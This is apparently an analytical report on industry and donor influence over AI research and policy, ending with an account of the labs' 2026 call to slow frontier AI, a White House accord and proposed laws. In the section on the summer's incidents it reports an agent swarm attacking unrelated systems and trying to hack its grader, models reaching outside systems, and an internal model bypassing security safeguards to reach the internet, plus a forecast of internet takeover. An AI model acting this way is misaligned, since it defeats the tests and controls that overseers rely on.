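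*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly studied models before release, through testing and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend), and paid less attention to bias in models already in use. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance, where a model in use could do serious harm.

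The universities did only slightly better, at 6%. Company priorities therefore can't fully explain this, unless universities have adopted them too. Professors may avoid these subjects because companies don't share data on how people use their models. Safety and reliability also made up a somewhat larger share of the companies' papers on generative AI than of the universities', so companies haven't simply neglected the subject.

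Influence over researchers' answers is a more serious charge, and the evidence for it is thinner. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues give an example from Meta. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Meta used a looser limit of 10% in a study of its products' benefits to well-being. In a study with academics of the 2020 election, people who stopped using the platform voted for Trump 2.6% less. The probability of getting a result at least that large by chance was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% after a correction for testing many outcomes. The researchers therefore treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the 10% limit Meta used in the well-being study.

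The correction was good practice, and different teams ran the two studies for different purposes. The example shows that a company could get more favourable answers by choosing its standards, but not that Meta did so deliberately. To test whether this happens in AI, researchers could compare company and university teams' results on the same safety question, or check how often companies publish tests that their models fail. For now, there is good evidence that companies influence which questions AI researchers ask, largely because they employ so many of them and own most of the computers, but much less evidence that they change the answers.

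### Donors and congressional fellows

Philanthropists have different motives from companies, since a foundation has nothing to sell. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped to create the year before. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

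The fellows were a small part of what Moskovitz and Tuna's foundations spent on AI and related risks:

- Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021.
- The RAND Corporation, a large think tank, received more than $15 million in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity.
- The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, received $5.2 million in late 2022.
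- Horizon received $2.9 million to get started and $11.8 million more in 2023, according to Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its senior staff, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had just joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

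Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts with this funding would push for licences that entrenched a few large companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Lazzaro (2023) called the influence covert in Fortune. That is an exaggeration, because Horizon named its fellows' workplaces on its website, though senators' constituents were unlikely to look there.

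The funders and their grantees rejected most of this. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme had no policy goals, didn't choose applicants for their views on long-term risk and didn't direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said rules for frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and help start-ups that didn't have to follow them. RAND said no funder could influence its conclusions. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy.

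Moskovitz's promise answers the charge of personal greed, but a donor who plans to give away the profits from Anthropic still has a reason to want the company to succeed. Horizon's denial is somewhat at odds with a 2022 Open Philanthropy document, which said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

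Politico also found direct evidence of an attempt to influence policy. In April 2023 a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed plan for AI licences to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations funded by the founder of eBay. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the plan wasn't finished.

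The claim that this served Anthropic is harder to defend. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, opposed licences in June 2023 because they looked "like picking winners". So donors who cared about catastrophic risk disagreed with Anthropic, which they had invested in, about a policy that was supposed to benefit it. Congress also never created the licences. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, there is reasonable evidence that people with this funding intended to change policy, but not that they changed it in the industry's favour.

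The fellowship has since grown. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised places for 2027 and reported more than 100 fellows and alumni. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which argues for donating to Horizon, says that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. If donors influence policy this way, most of the effect may come years later, when former fellows run committees and agencies.

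People who criticize the AI companies have donors too. Strauss and colleagues thank three foundations, including the Omidyar Network. These donors may be less wealthy or less focused on AI than Moskovitz, but readers can also ask what they wanted and whether the researchers would have reached the same conclusion without their money.

### Who pays the people who test AI?

If governments require safety tests, the people who run the tests and write the standards will have a lot of influence. They could become dependent on AI companies for money, access to models, and staff, since they often hire people who used to build the models.

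The Frontier Model Forum is openly an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and its members fund it. Its safety advice may still be sound, but a government that adopted its standards unchanged would be letting the companies write their own rules.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes in Britain and the United States, so they don't need the companies' money. However, the American institute got early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through voluntary agreements. Its first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led a research team at OpenAI. The private evaluator METR relies mainly on donations and says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has used free access and computing credits from them. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI.

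Relying on a company for access can distort research even when the company doesn't fund it. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues describe academics who joined a data-sharing project with Facebook in 2018 and waited almost two years for the data. After writing several papers, the academics learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Facebook had identified. Nobody showed that the omission was deliberate, but the academics had no other data to check against. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if a developer provided a model that differed from the one it later released.

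Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that auditors could have incentives to please the companies they assess. One pointed out that auditors and company staff attend the same events, so they may come to see the issues in the same way. Others said that companies can afford to send more people to the bodies that write technical standards. Influence through private regulators such as auditors came up in six of the 17 interviews, while influence through academia came up in ten. Private regulators may have come up less often because AI auditing was still a tiny business in early 2024.

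Laws can reduce these problems. The Illinois audit law forbids payment that depends on an auditor's findings, although an auditor that hopes for next year's contract may still want to please the developer. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and charge the developer for the work. Guaranteed access to models would help more than public funding alone, since even a well-funded institute can't test a model it isn't allowed to use.

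### Experts who opposed their employers

People who take a company's money don't always side with it. One academic whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described standing with a group of fierce critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference. When asked, a large share of the group said they had at some point been affiliated with Google's DeepMind.

Employees have done the same at greater personal risk. Google forced out Timnit Gebru in 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on problems with large language models, though Google said she had resigned. Frances Haugen leaked Meta's internal research on Instagram's harm to teenagers' mental health. Four other people at Meta gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta said any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. Evan Hubinger, while working at Anthropic,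 publicly agreed that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.

These cases are evidence against the idea that companies control what their researchers think. But a company can control what its researchers publish, since the public learned about Meta's findings only when employees broke the rules. The cases are also poor evidence of how often researchers stay silent, because those who do don't appear in the news.

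If governments ignored everyone with ties to the industry, they would lose most of the people who have worked on frontier models. Even Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, who are among the industry's harsher critics, reject a complete separation between companies and universities. They want journals to check authors' ties and governments to give independent researchers access to data. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a cryptocurrency company that sent former senior officials to a hearing, where they offered both "genuinely helpful information" and points that suited their employer. To use such testimony, Congress needs enough expertise of its own to tell the two apart.

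Officials also risk treating a job at a leading laboratory as proof of expertise on every question about AI. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) objected to the common belief that "the AI labs have the best scientists" and therefore know what they are talking about. An engineer who trains frontier models probably knows more than a professor about how these models fail, but has no special knowledge of labour markets, constitutional law or how much risk the public should accept.

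Zwetsloot said that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them, and hoped that fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. In 2024, only nine new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities went to work for a government. Agencies can also hire experienced people, but many of them will come from the companies.

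## Did the leading labs' call for a slowdown give them power over the rules?

On September 12, 2026, leaders of the four biggest AI labs publicly agreed that they should develop AI more slowly. Congress was already alarmed about the technology, and the midterm elections were less than eight weeks away. The labs' actions over the next eleven weeks are a better test of their motives than the 2023 extinction statement, because this time they proposed specific limits and could adopt some of them on their own.

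Supporters and critics have explained the call in three ways:

- The executives are sincerely alarmed. If so, they should slow their own work before a law makes them, accept rules that weigh on the leading companies, and keep asking for those rules even when the government offers something softer.
- They want to exclude rivals. If so, they should ask for rules that cost smaller or newer companies more. They shouldn't slow down alone, since that would help the rivals.
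- They want to avoid binding law. If so, they should make promises while a law looks likely, accept a voluntary agreement in its place, and then stop asking for a law.

More than one explanation could be right, and the answer may differ from company to company.

### What had gone wrong by September

Much of the alarm came from what the labs' own models had done. The essay that started the episode, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), described an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The swarm also tried to hack into the "grader" that was evaluating its performance.

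Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei thought a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months by building a persistent network of hijacked computers. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

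Amodei's other reason, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. He attributed this mainly to AI systems helping to build the next ones, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

The companies had little reason to invent the incidents, which embarrassed them and gave regulators something to investigate. The forecast is much less certain, but it is unusually easy to check because its 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027.

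Before the essay came out, legislators were already pressing House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep members in session to deal with AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The timing fits the view that the labs wanted to avoid binding law, but executives frightened by the summer's incidents would have spoken up at about the same time.

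### What Amodei proposed

By "pacing", Amodei meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He didn't mean that anyone should stop training models. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
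2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and called on governments to require them at other frontier companies. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. He also set a limit on the plan, writing that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

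Amodei hadn't supported a pause in 2023. He argued that models were so weak then that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is reasonable, but his commercial position had also changed. By 2026 Anthropic had moved ahead of OpenAI, and a company in the lead has more to gain from a slower race than one trying to catch up, at least if everyone slows down together.

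In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei believed what he was saying but argued that all of the proposals benefited Anthropic. He noted that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's share sale. He also criticized the comparison with banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they supervise. Those supervisors are backed by the government and the threat of large fines, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its evaluators' access at any time. Karpf also argued that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them will eventually apply to join the company. He expected the arrangement to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron, more than modern bank supervision.

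The objection about legal force is strong, but it supports making embedded evaluators compulsory, which Amodei had asked governments to do at other companies. Karpf also wrote that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. That doesn't match an earlier 2026 essay, in which Amodei wanted "more serious and binding regulation", modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's control of aircraft.

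### Nine hours of agreement

Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman posted that he agreed and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

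Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. As with California's SB 1047, one of the companies best able to afford new rules was against them, so the large AI companies don't all have the same interests.

That night, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. It was a fair test, because a company that only wants to burden its rivals has no reason to slow down first.

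### The lawsuit and the waiver

The idea that companies should coordinate soon faced an antitrust challenge. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly Musk's xAI), alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

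Under American law, a company may decide on its own to slow down, but competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce. Praising a rival's essay on social media is weak evidence of such an agreement, unless the companies also made arrangements in private.

The subscribers' suspicion is still worth taking seriously, because a shared slowdown could be very profitable. Suppose a lab spends $3 billion on a model that then earns $500 million a month until a competitor releases a better one. If that happens after eight months, the lab profits by $1 billion. If all the labs slow down and it happens after a year, the lab profits by $3 billion. A lab that slows down alone gains nothing, since its competitors' better models still arrive on schedule. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

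This motive differs from a wish to exclude rivals, because the labs could all profit without driving anyone out. It would also give them a reason to want government enforcement of the slowdown, since any company that refused to join could take their customers. But executives who were afraid of AI would want enforcement too, because no lab can make the others wait.

An antitrust waiver could let companies share the results of safety tests, or warn each other about a dangerous technique, without letting them agree on release dates. Congress gave joint research ventures similar, limited relief in 1984. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

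### The White House accord

On September 29, the day he ordered agencies to rename AI, President Trump signed an agreement with six executives at the White House. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for his company. The other two were the chief executives of Google and Nvidia, Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

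1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
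4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. According to the accord, "it may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time.

Three of the accord's four layers are inside the company. The fourth is an outside auditor, but the company finds its own auditor, and neither the auditor nor the board committee answers to the public. None of the layers limits how fast a company may train or release models, so the accord left out the slowdown, which probably explains why Zuckerberg could sign it. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That overstates the similarity, because an auditor could meet the accord's terms without working inside the company or having an employee's access.

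Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino notes that it created no new regulatory requirements. Basu wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that the accord made industry self-regulation Washington's official response to the summer's safety failures. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

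This is roughly what we would expect if the labs had wanted to avoid a law. But Trump already opposed new safety rules, and he might well have preferred self-regulation whatever the executives asked for. Zuckerberg and Huang may have gained the most from the accord, since it gave companies a presidential endorsement for managing their own risks and included no request to slow down.

On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu notes that the story appeared midway through an OpenAI event where Altman presented products designed to work more independently. If the report is right, self-policing had already failed at one of the companies that had just promised more of it.

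### The appeals of November 30

Two months later, the labs asked for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.

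The most unusual part is the speed limit, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a frontier model before using it to help develop the next. Without a wait, each new model can immediately start improving its successor, and people may have no time to examine any of them. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model, as VandeHei and Allen report. He argued that only a law could make every company comply.

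A power to block training goes well beyond Anthropic's leaked October draft, under which only a court could have stopped a model. Amodei also changed course on state laws. He now wanted any federal law to set a minimum that most state rules could exceed, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. He also wrote that obeying the law shouldn't protect an AI company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. A company that wanted a light national law to protect it from state rules and lawsuits would have asked for the opposite on both points.

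Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and they wanted labs to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said in an interview that week that there was no way forward without regulation. VandeHei and Allen list no similar appeal from Meta, xAI or Nvidia.

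Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture, mainly because of its fixed costs. He had said in September that the labs could disprove this by slowing down voluntarily, and by then both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed training. He may have thought the delays were too small to count, or been judging only the proposed law, which could burden small companies whatever Anthropic did on its own.

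Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticized Amodei from the other side. He agreed with Amodei about state laws and lawsuits but thought that even Anthropic's best practices were "woefully inadequate". Amodei wants Anthropic to stay near the front so that competitors copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replied that staying near the front also pushes competitors to build superintelligence sooner, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Some of the labs' own staff were even more worried. VandeHei and Allen report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely.

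### What the labs gave up

Anthropic accepted several costs that no law required, which Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes:

- It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by then.
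- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, which are programs that detect misuse.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior researchers.
- It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving later models.

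Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay gives up half. He also said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. That makes it better evidence of voluntary caution than OpenAI's September delay, which followed the discovery that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Outsiders can't easily check whether an ordinary technical problem would have held up training anyway, but embedded evaluators might be able to.

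The 14-day wait is much weaker evidence, because it is only about a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to require. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) saw the gap as a sign of investor pressure on AI labs. Amodei called the wait an experiment that could get longer. A company that waited 90 days while its competitors did not wait could quickly lose its lead. That risk is a good reason to ask for a law, though it also gives the company a convenient excuse to do less in the meantime.

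In 2026, OpenAI postponed selling shares to the public. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Staying private also let it avoid the disclosures that a public company has to make.

Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's caution. Its shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have thought that a law would slow Anthropic's competitors too, that the delay was too short to matter, or that the company was less likely to cause a disaster. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which, and the price was already volatile, having fallen below the $83 offer price the week before. But the rise shows that a company can announce a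 costly safety measure without an immediate fall in its share price.

The labs also stood to gain influence over the law. Amodei's essays listed provisions that Congress could adopt when several members wanted to act but few had the expertise to write their own. He also backed three bills meant to restrain China's AI industry, and such restrictions would directly hurt some of Anthropic's competitors. He has supported export controls for years on national security grounds, so his support may not have been part of a commercial plan, but the controls are the clearest example in the programme of a rule that excludes rivals.

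### Who was in charge by December

VandeHei and Allen summed up the eleven weeks after the first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". The White House had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The state safety laws passed before the call remained in force, but none limits how fast companies develop AI. Companies still decided when to train a frontier model, when it was safe enough to release, and which outsiders could inspect it.

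Anthropic's share filing shows who makes such decisions at the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share, held by a company they own. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing this control. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although amendments could change it.

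The arrangement makes it easier for Anthropic to be cautious, because shareholders who dislike a delay can't outvote the founders. Pressure from investors is therefore a less convincing excuse for the 14-day wait than it would be at most companies, although Anthropic still needs money for computing power. But the arrangement also protects bad decisions. If Anthropic's leaders decide in January that the next model is safe enough to train, neither the public nor the company's new shareholders will be able to stop them. The trust could replace directors, but it isn't accountable to voters.

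### Which predictions held?

The theory that the labs wanted to exclude rivals fits the evidence least well. Anthropic slowed down on its own, and a 60- to 90-day wait would mainly affect frontier companies, giving smaller American developers time to catch up. But if Congress writes a bill with a low threshold and a long list of audits, the same principles could burden a start-up far more than Anthropic.

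The theory that the labs wanted to avoid binding law fits what they did in September better than what they did in November. They made promises when a law looked possible and then signed a voluntary accord, but Anthropic and OpenAI kept asking for limits when they could have cited the accord and stopped. The theory fits Meta and Nvidia better, since their chief executives signed the accord and didn't join the renewed appeals.

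Anthropic's behaviour doesn't rule out the possibility that it was trying to head off a stricter law. Democrats had just won control of Congress, and a company that expects a strict law may ask for a milder one first, as Philip Morris did in 2001. Amodei's request for a power to block training would be an odd way to get a mild law, but he made it in an essay, which commits Anthropic to little, and the company hasn't yet had to support a bill that includes that power.

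The theory that the labs were sincerely alarmed predicted both the delays and the renewed appeals, and it explains Anthropic's conduct better than the other two theories do. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, whose training delay followed a security failure, and weaker still for Google and xAI, whose leaders endorsed the slowdown but where no delays have been reported. Sincere alarm also doesn't rule out self-interest, since an executive can fear what a race might produce and also see that a slower one would be more profitable.

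The labs ended the eleven weeks with about as much formal authority over AI as they had at the start, because no government took any of it away. Their call may have increased their influence over the agenda. Amodei's September 12 essay proposed outside evaluators, and a presidential accord 17 days later included a weaker version of the idea. But the accord left out the slowdown, his main request. Any power the warnings gave the labs over the rules wasn't enough to get the rules Anthropic said it wanted.

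The new Congress will provide a better test. If it considers a bill with a mandatory waiting period and a power to block training, lobbying records and proposed amendments will show whether the labs defend those provisions or try to weaken them. Anthropic must decide sooner, in January, whether to start training its next model or extend the delay, possibly while its competitors keep going.
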